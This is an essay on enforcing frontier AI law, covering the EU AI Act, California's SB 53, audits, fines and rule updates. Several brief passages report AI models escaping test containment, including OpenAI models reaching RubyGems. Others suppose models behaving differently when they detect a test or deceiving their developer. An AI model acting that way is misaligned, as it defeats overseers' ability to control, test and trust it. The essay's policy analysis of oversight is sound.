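SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it plans a release. EU law is less clear, because the AI Act's duties for these models fall on companies that place them on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines extend this to a model used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer service would probably qualify, but one that only designs experiments for the next model might not.

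*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would bring internal use within its scope, and objections to them. The most complicated objection concerns an exception for scientific research and development. The exception makes sense for a university testing an idea, but a frontier developer could describe almost any use of its best model as research. Andrš warns companies not to assume that the law doesn't cover an unreleased model.

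Distillation makes this uncertainty more serious. A company could train a teacher model with 10^27 operations, use it only internally, and sell a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^25. It could then argue that the teacher isn't on the market and that the distilled model used too little compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission might cite another passage in its guidelines, which treats anything a company later develops from a model as part of the same model. But if the company trained the distilled model from scratch on the teacher's outputs, it could reply that it is a separate model.

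Legislators can cover models used inside a company by making safety duties start when the company trains a model or first uses it extensively, as well as when it sells one. Officials cannot see a model running on a company's own servers, so such a rule would still depend on companies' reports, inspections or whistleblowers. It would also have to allow companies to run a model in order to test it.

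### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights counts as a release under both laws. SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, and the Commission's guidelines treat uploading one to a public repository as a release.

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, on the grounds that publishing a model already makes it more transparent and helps research. The guidelines interpret this exemption narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to sign a separate agreement, as Meta's Llama licences have done. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. This limit is right, because openness doesn't stop someone from misusing a dangerous model.

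Anyone can then modify the published model, so legislators have to decide when the modifier becomes responsible. The Commission holds the modifier responsible if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the 400-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), or less than 3.6 × 10^23 operations for this model. Someone who fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards would therefore stay far below the limit. SB 53 doesn't cover that person either, because it applies only to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

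Even companies with large projects can find the count confusing. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models that a developer built by further training existing ones, counts 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger model and concludes that it is below the EU's 10^25 line. Two stages of the further training make up 85% of that total, so it can hardly include the original training. The guidelines would instead compare the operations used in the new training with a third of those used in the original. The conclusion about systemic risk is probably still right, because a third of the operations for any model above 10^25 is at least 3.3 × 10^24, about seven times what the developer used.

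Lowering the limit for modifiers would bring thousands of hobbyists and small firms under rules meant for frontier developers, and the people most likely to misuse a model would ignore the rules anyway. It makes more sense to require the original developer to test what others could turn the model into before it publishes the weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 with the model whose publication Altman had postponed. It trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see how far an attacker could get.

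A foreign developer may try to avoid the EU's rules by excluding Europe in its licence. If another company builds the model into a product and sells the product there, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. A start-up with ten employees could therefore become responsible for documenting and testing a model that it didn't train and whose training data it has never seen.

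## Checking compliance and setting penalties

A developer knows how many times it tested a model, which results it left out of its report and which engineers were worried, while a regulator starts with only the report. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model, and a developer runs it five times on one such model with slightly different settings. If the runs are independent, there is a 67% chance that the model passes at least once. The developer can then publish only a passing run without saying anything false in its report.

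### Documents and incident reports

An official who demands the results of every run will also see the other four, unless the company lies. The EU's AI Office has been able to make such demands since 2 August 2026. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Act also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

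Documents can show whether a company followed its own procedures, and officials can check some of them against each other. If a company says it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, but its records show 10,000 H100 chips running at half speed for 84 days, the true figure is about four times as high. This fails when officials don't know what to ask for, or when a company sends more documents than they can read. An open letter to European leaders, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results.

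Incident reports don't require an inspector, but the company has to notice the incident, decide that the law covers it and disclose it. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit the report that the AI Act required. Officials can discover a missing report when an outside victim complains, but nobody outside the company will notice if a model deceives only its own developer.

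Aviation regulators get more reports of mistakes by being lenient with people who report their own. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. An AI regulator could treat companies the same way, although a company's lawyers can make a deliberate violation look accidental.

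### Auditors whom the company pays

An outside auditor can interview staff, read internal logs and watch tests to establish whether a company's controls exist and whether anybody uses them. The state doesn't have to hire the auditor. The six companies in the White House Accord have promised to engage one by 31 December. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it.

Financial auditors have long had a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen would have risked both fees by rejecting the accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after years of accounts that hid its debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers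 to independent directors, and created a public body to inspect auditors' work. The reforms didn't make audits reliable. In 2024 the inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, though the inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a bigger change. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, repeated some of their measurements and later rewarded them for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment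 can't show how much each change contributed, because most of them were introduced at the same time.

The AI Office plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and on their financial and managerial independence from the developer, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. This is a sensible start, but only 19 organisations took part in the workshop on the proposal, and evaluators have few developers to work for. An evaluator with four customers who pay equally loses a quarter of its income if one leaves. Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to developers would address this dependence more directly than a score.

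### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful. It later admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled FAA officials about this change. These were the officials who decided on pilot training. A House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes also found a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

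The FAA had decades of experience, detailed standards and the power to refuse approval, but it still missed the problem because it depended on Boeing for information. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate checks to company employees, because most of the experts work at AI companies. If it does, it should choose which employees act for it, talk to them without their managers present, and have its own staff review the newest and most dangerous features. The FAA would have known to review Boeing's software itself only if someone had told it how much the software had changed.

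### Government testers

Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on the company's account of its results. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. It can use these powers when documents don't settle whether a company complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

Tests can reveal dangers in an AI model, but passing them doesn't prove that the model is safe. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, where one car produced up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody designed them to. The equivalent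 of a road test would be to examine records of ordinary use, which the developer holds and which contain its customers' private data.

Testers also have to make sure they get the model the company will sell. A developer that changes its product every few weeks can submit one version and release another without intending to deceive anyone.

### Employees who speak up

In the example of the five test runs, an engineer who saw the other four could tell an official which file to ask for, which would cost less than any inspection. But only a few people may know about a given problem, and they have a lot to lose by reporting it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of departing employees who criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never done so, and dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

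Financial rewards can offset some of the risk of whistleblowing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and has paid out over $2 billion. Similar rewards would offset little of the risk under California's AI law, because 30% of its maximum fine is $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

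The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office reserves the right to interview the companies' staff. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but European law may not help her much if her Californian employer then fires her. Some whistleblowers will be wrong or have unrelated grievances, so officials still have to check what they report.

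### Staff and money

Enforcement requires staff. The AI Office unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Three days later, McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 were in addition to the 36, the team would have only about two people for each company that received a request for information in the first month of enforcement. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030 (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)). A scientific panel of 60 outside experts also advises the office, but its members have other jobs.

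National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, but they started late. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai, drawing on a European Parliament briefing, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

The American bodies have less power. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and no statute requires developers to provide them. Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, enough for 20 evaluators at $500,000 each, including equipment. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also lacks legal powers over developers, has about £66 million a year.

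Under California's SB 53, AI companies report safety incidents to the state's emergency services agency, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The law doesn't give the agency power to inspect models. The attorney general can subpoena documents but has to decide which companies are worth investigating.

Governments can't match what AI companies pay. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. Some experts will accept a public salary for a few years because the work matters to them, but a regulator that relies on them will keep losing its most experienced people to the companies they used to check. A mandatory waiting period before such moves would protect the regulator's independence but also make its jobs harder to fill.

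### How large a fine has to be

In the two-firm example, a firm gains 16.8 by skipping its tests. If officials catch one such firm in four, the fine has to exceed 67.2, because a 25% chance of paying 67.2 costs the firm 16.8 on average. If they catch half, a fine above 33.6 is enough. A government can therefore save on inspectors by raising fines, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968. But 67.2 is more than the 65.8 that a firm expects to earn by skipping while its rival tests, so a firm without other assets could not pay the fine.

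If officials also wrongly fine one careful firm in twenty, testing reduces the chance of a fine only from 25% to 5%, so the fine has to be even higher, above 84.

The table applies the same calculation to real maximum fines, assuming a company has yearly revenue of $50 billion and a 25% chance of paying the maximum. The last column shows how large the gain from a violation could be before it exceeded the expected fine.

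| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Gain it would cancel |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| US Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner | $250,000 per violation per day | $23 million for one violation lasting a year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $375 million |

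The Senate bill would also create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of revenue, which some reports give as the EU's maximum, only for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

The state fines are tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a quarter. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations, at $1 million each, to match the $1.5 billion that the Commission could demand from a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its duties faces no fine under the law.

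Even the EU's maximum fine would not deter the violation in the two-firm example. If the market's value of 100 is yearly revenue and firm A has no other business, the fine would be 3% of A's revenue of 70, or 2.1. A would keep most of its gain of 16.8 even if officials were certain to catch it. A cap based on revenue works for violations that save a company the price of some testing, but not for one that wins a large part of the market.

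A company that breaks the rules can also lose customers, face shareholder lawsuits and provoke a stricter law. For a well-known developer, these consequences may well be worse than a $1 million fine. They depend on publicity, though, so they add little to the fine when the regulator handles a case confidentially.

Fines can also discourage companies from reporting their own violations. A company that comes forward will certainly pay, but if it stays silent, it has a 75% chance of paying nothing. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the government has to either reduce the fine for companies that come forward to less than a quarter of the normal fine or add a penalty for concealment of more than three times the normal fine.

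### Withdrawing models and punishing executives

The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A spokesman said in September that it could do this "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Unlike a fine, a withdrawal ends the danger from a model that the developer controls, but it comes too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

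The threat of withdrawal may not be enough to make a company test its models. Suppose firm A skips its tests while B tests, and officials have a 25% chance of catching A and taking away everything it earns in this market. A's expected payoff is still 49.35, slightly more than the 49 it would get by testing. Officials may also hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of hospitals and businesses use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. If a developer replaces its models every four months, an order that takes six months to prepare will apply to a model it has already retired.

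Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require specific safeguards, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company solves the problem. The order could apply to whichever model the company is testing, so the company couldn't avoid it by replacing the model. Customers would also lose nothing if the restriction covered only tests.

Governments can also punish the people who make the decisions. Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, but a manager sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally. Since 2002, chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their company's accounts personally, and one who wilfully certifies accounts they know to be false can go to prison for up to 20 years.

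In practice, prosecutors often charge employees below the top executives. The only person they charged over the 737 MAX was one of the two Boeing pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A US court sentenced a Volkswagen manager to seven years in prison in 2017, but he ran an office that dealt with American regulators and was not on the board. Broad personal liability could also scare good people away from safety jobs, since the person who signs off on a model can't be sure what it will do.

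A narrower duty would avoid most of this. A law could require the chief executive to certify that the company has given the regulator the results of every safety test, including the ones it discarded. Executives can find out whether that is true, and certifying the selective report in the five-run example would be a lie. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 similarly makes senior managers criminally liable in some cases when their company fails to answer the regulator's requests for information.

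### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models received the security questions. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A later Reuters report, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), says that all 30 received questions about safety and that Chinese companies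 were among them.

The office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's break-ins because it found the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed that the office had asked both companies about every case in which a model escaped containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. Uuk reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

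These are good questions, and the office put them to the right companies within four months of getting its powers, but it still depends on those companies for the answers. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, an order to change a model or an evaluation of its own. The open letter that Uuk summarises urged it to take those steps.

If it does, a company could invoke the AI Act's research exception, because the break-ins happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers have made this argument. But the Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there was no clear consensus. The EU's courts would have to decide, which usually takes a long time.

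The Commission's own investigations are also slow. In December 2023 it opened a case against the social network X under another new law, the Digital Services Act, and it imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would come in the second half of 2028. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced every model that the requests concern.

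## Keeping rules current after they pass

Frontier developers replace their models every few months, but the EU took more than three years to turn its proposal for the AI Act into a published law. In that time the technology changed so much that legislators added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the first draft hadn't covered. Two years after publication they amended the Act because neither companies nor national authorities were ready for the rules that had not yet taken effect.

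### A law about uses

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. It required chatbot providers only to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

This approach suits software that does one job. A company that sells a program for ranking CVs knows what the program is for and has usually chosen the data that trained it. A developer of a large language model trains it once, and thousands of companies then use it to write letters, rank CVs or answer patients' questions. Under the 2021 proposal, a small firm that built a CV-ranking product on such a model would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen, while the developer that chose the data would have had few duties or none.

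The drafters expected AI to change, so they let the Commission add high-risk uses without a new law, but only within eight areas they listed, such as employment and education. That power did not cover models built for no particular use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still working on the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy objected that November because they wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024.

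The slow process had one advantage. If the EU had finished the law in 18 months, just before ChatGPT came out, it would have needed a second law for general-purpose models.

### Why missing standards held up the law

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a company that sells CV software needs to know whether 90% accuracy is enough and how to measure it. Since 1985 the EU has often left such details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the EU's ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, private standards bodies draft it, and the Commission reviews the result. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

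Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the AI standards in a joint committee. The Commission requested them in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, so the committee began writing standards for a law whose text was still changing. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. That October, they decided to cut the number of stages before publication and give the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, a package of measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

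CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the release of the first standard, on quality management, at the end of July 2026, more than three years after the request. The rest were still in development in October.

Standards are voluntary, so the law could have started without them, and companies could have shown compliance in other ways. But some manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products only if they have followed harmonised standards that cover every requirement. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment. National authorities must approve these bodies, and several governments had not yet set up those authorities. A careful company could therefore have finished a product but had no standard to follow and no approved body to assess it.

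When standards are late, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that have the same legal effect, but it had not done so by the summer of 2026. It also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the start of the high-risk rules depend on when the standards were ready. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes a plan in which the rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with two final dates as the latest possible starts. The Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards and made the final dates the starting dates.

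| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as marking AI-made images | August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
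| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started. Companies had known the likely outcome for months, but a company that waited for legal certainty would have had less than a week to comply if the final vote had failed.

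Under the Commission's plan, companies would not have had to follow the rules before standards existed. But the plan would also have let the standards committee, which includes companies' experts, influence when the rules took effect. Fixed dates prevent that, but the rules may again take effect before the standards exist. In October 2026 the committee had 14 months left until the first date.

### A code of practice in nine months

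The rules for general-purpose models started on time, although they had no harmonised standards either. As of October 2026, the Commission had still not requested any. Developers instead have a code of practice, a detailed guide to meeting the Act's duties.

The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and almost 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups signed up to comment on the drafts. The chairs published the final version on 10 July 2025, two months late but before the rules began to apply on 2 August. They could work faster than a standards committee, which needs broad agreement, because they only had to listen to the participants.

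The code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk. Each developer must write a framework that covers at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must also define in advance which risks it will accept, test its models with up-to-date methods, usually bring in outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report on each model. If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer must report the theft within five days, even if nobody is hurt, which is stricter than California's SB 53.

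Like SB 53, the code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. It mostly refers to the "state of the art" instead of naming particular tests, so it should go out of date slowly, but developers and officials can disagree about what the state of the art is.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

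The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply, and officials have to show otherwise. Following the code only counts as evidence of compliance, and the Commission may still decide that the company hasn't done enough. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code for the whole EU, because the European Parliament and Council reasoned that a code's limited legal effect made formal approval unnecessary. The Commission now only publishes its opinion on whether a code is adequate, which makes a new version easier to adopt.

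### Correction or retreat

Supporters of the delay argue that without it, companies would have spent heavily guessing what the law required. According to the amendment's explanation, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the aim as giving companies the standards and guidelines before the duties start. Banks, many of which use AI to decide who gets a loan, welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The amendment also made the law stricter in some ways, adding a ban and giving the AI Office new powers to inspect some AI systems.

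Critics think the European Commission gave in to lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman answered that "there is no stop the clock". Less than five months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules on AI in hiring and lending by up to 16 months. More than 100 campaign groups and trade unions had urged it not to weaken its digital laws.

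The delay will reduce some protections well beyond 2027. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on sale before the starting date unless its design changes significantly. If one unit was on sale by then, the company can go on selling others of the same type. A company that launches a CV-ranking program in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the new requirements, which would have applied from the first sale under the original date. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve the program, because a major redesign would end the exemption. Public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

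The amendment also weakened or moved other duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. AI in machinery is no longer directly subject to most of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028, and workers near those machines will wait longer for these protections if it is late.

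By the summer of 2026, postponing the high-risk rules was probably better than starting them with hardly any standards ready and authorities still missing, since enforcement would have varied from country to country. But the Commission had known since April 2025 that the standards were late and had more than a year to write its own specifications. The missing standards and the lobbying were both reasons to delay, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. Raposo objects instead that the amendment left the Act's demands largely unchanged.

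The delay matters much less for frontier models because the rules that cover their developers kept their original dates, even though legislators had added those rules last.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it started

Colorado has revised its AI rules more often than the EU has. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed a law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies using such systems would have had to assess the systems' effects every year. Polis wrote that he had reservations and asked legislators to improve the law before its February 2026 start date.

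Legislators couldn't agree on how to change the law. A bill to revise it failed in May 2025, and in a special session that August they only moved the starting date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before any company had to comply with the original law, they replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments and concentrates on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them.

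The dispute over Colorado's law was about who should be responsible for discrimination and how much companies should have to do. New technology had not made the law outdated, as ChatGPT did with the EU's first draft. The attorney general had the power to fill in details. That kind of power lets an agency update a number or a test method, but not settle a disagreement that legislators left open when they passed the law.

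Repeated changes also give companies a reason to wait. Suppose preparing for a rule early costs $300,000 and preparing at the last moment costs $450,000. If a company sees more than a one-in-three chance that legislators will drop the rule first, waiting is cheaper on average. In Colorado, companies that prepared early for the yearly assessments wasted at least part of the money they spent, and other companies will remember that when the next state passes an AI law.

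### Leaving the details to officials

Legislators can avoid some of these rewrites by deciding in advance who may update a rule and how. The tools differ greatly in speed.

| Tool | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | EU AI Act, from proposal to publication | 39 months |
| Harmonised standard | First standard for the AI Act, from request to announcement | 38 months |
| Agency rule | US limits on chip exports, from first version to revision | 12 months |
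| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models, from start to final version | 9 months |
| Amendment | EU's 2026 amendment, from proposal to taking effect | 8 months |
| Emergency order | Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in the US after the second crash | 3 days |

A legislature can write a broad duty and let an agency work out what it means. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate air pollutants that endanger public health. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the law, and within three years the agency had issued rules for cars. Congress didn't have to pass a new law, but it also never voted on the change. In February 2026, under a different president, the agency revoked the finding that the rules were based on. A car maker that plans a model five years ahead can't know which policy will apply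 when the car goes on sale.

American courts have also made broad duties riskier, because in 2024 they stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. If Congress wants CAISI to set standards for frontier models, it will have to state clearly which decisions CAISI may make.

A narrower method is to put a number in the law and let officials change it, as the AI Act does with its compute threshold. The Commission can adopt a new figure, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to make such changes renews every five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

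The United States has used this kind of power on AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and data transfer speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower data transfer, and a year later the department changed the limits to cover it. If the limits had been fixed in a statute, that version would have stayed exempt until Congress acted. But officials who can change rules quickly can also surprise companies. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the government said it would grant the licences.

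Delegated powers can loosen a law as easily as tighten it. The EU's amendment requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where other product laws protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit the Act's duties there. This could remove duplicate requirements, but manufacturers will have a strong incentive to argue that the laws already covering their products are sufficient.

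Codes and standards move rule-writing further from elected politicians. The European Commission describes standard-setting as "a private, independently operating activity", and its staff attend the AI standards committee without a vote. Yet the EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It said that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the committee's minutes are not public. When the group asked who employed the committee's experts, the Commission's digital department said it had no documents showing this. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission in November to make the process more open.

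The Commission can refuse to list a standard, and the Parliament or a member state can object to one already listed. But they have to find any weak clause in a long technical document, and the people who understand the document best are often the ones who wrote it.

### Dates that force a decision

A law can also require periodic reviews of its own rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Legislators cited this duty when they added the ban on AI-made sexual images. The Act's wider evaluations come every four years, which is slow for AI. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, it would fall 64-fold in the four years between evaluations, but less than threefold between yearly reviews.

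Reviews keep the law fairly predictable for companies and leave decisions about changing it to the legislature, but they may not lead to any changes. The GDPR requires the European Commission to report on it every four years. The reports of 2020 and 2024 didn't lead to a rewrite, and the Commission first proposed substantial changes in November 2025, after complaints about European competitiveness had made the subject urgent.

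An expiry date, or sunset clause, is harder to ignore. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and made several of them temporary. Under one of these, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The power came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Without the deadline, opponents would first have had to persuade Congress to take up the subject.

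But under the same clause, the power lapsed in March 2020 without a vote to end it, because the two houses couldn't agree on another renewal. If a law on frontier models expired this way, a deadlock would free developers from its duties. Companies that dislike the law would only have to block its renewal, which is much easier than getting it repealed. An expiry date therefore makes more sense for a particular threshold or test than for a duty to report accidents.

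### Emergency orders and private regulators

Emergency powers are the fastest tool and the hardest to use well. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the EU had done so. The agency had the same power after the first crash, in October 2018. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

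Officials there had the legal power to act, but they waited because acting meant imposing a large and certain cost on a company to prevent a harm that might not happen. An AI regulator with the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would face the same choice with less data, since aircraft accidents have a longer record than AI ones. An emergency order also takes effect before the company can argue its case in full, so the law should require a quick hearing afterwards and end the order automatically if officials don't justify it by a deadline. The deadline should be short because emergency measures tend to last, as when the 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months.

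In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed another way to keep rules current. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to write and enforce detailed rules that achieve it. Each AI company would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. Private regulators could match industry salaries and rewrite a test in weeks, and competition would reward those that found cheaper ways to reach the target. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would do the testing part of this job.

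Credit ratings show how rules that rely on private assessors can fail. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let financial firms use ratings from agencies it recognised to meet some of its rules. Companies paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

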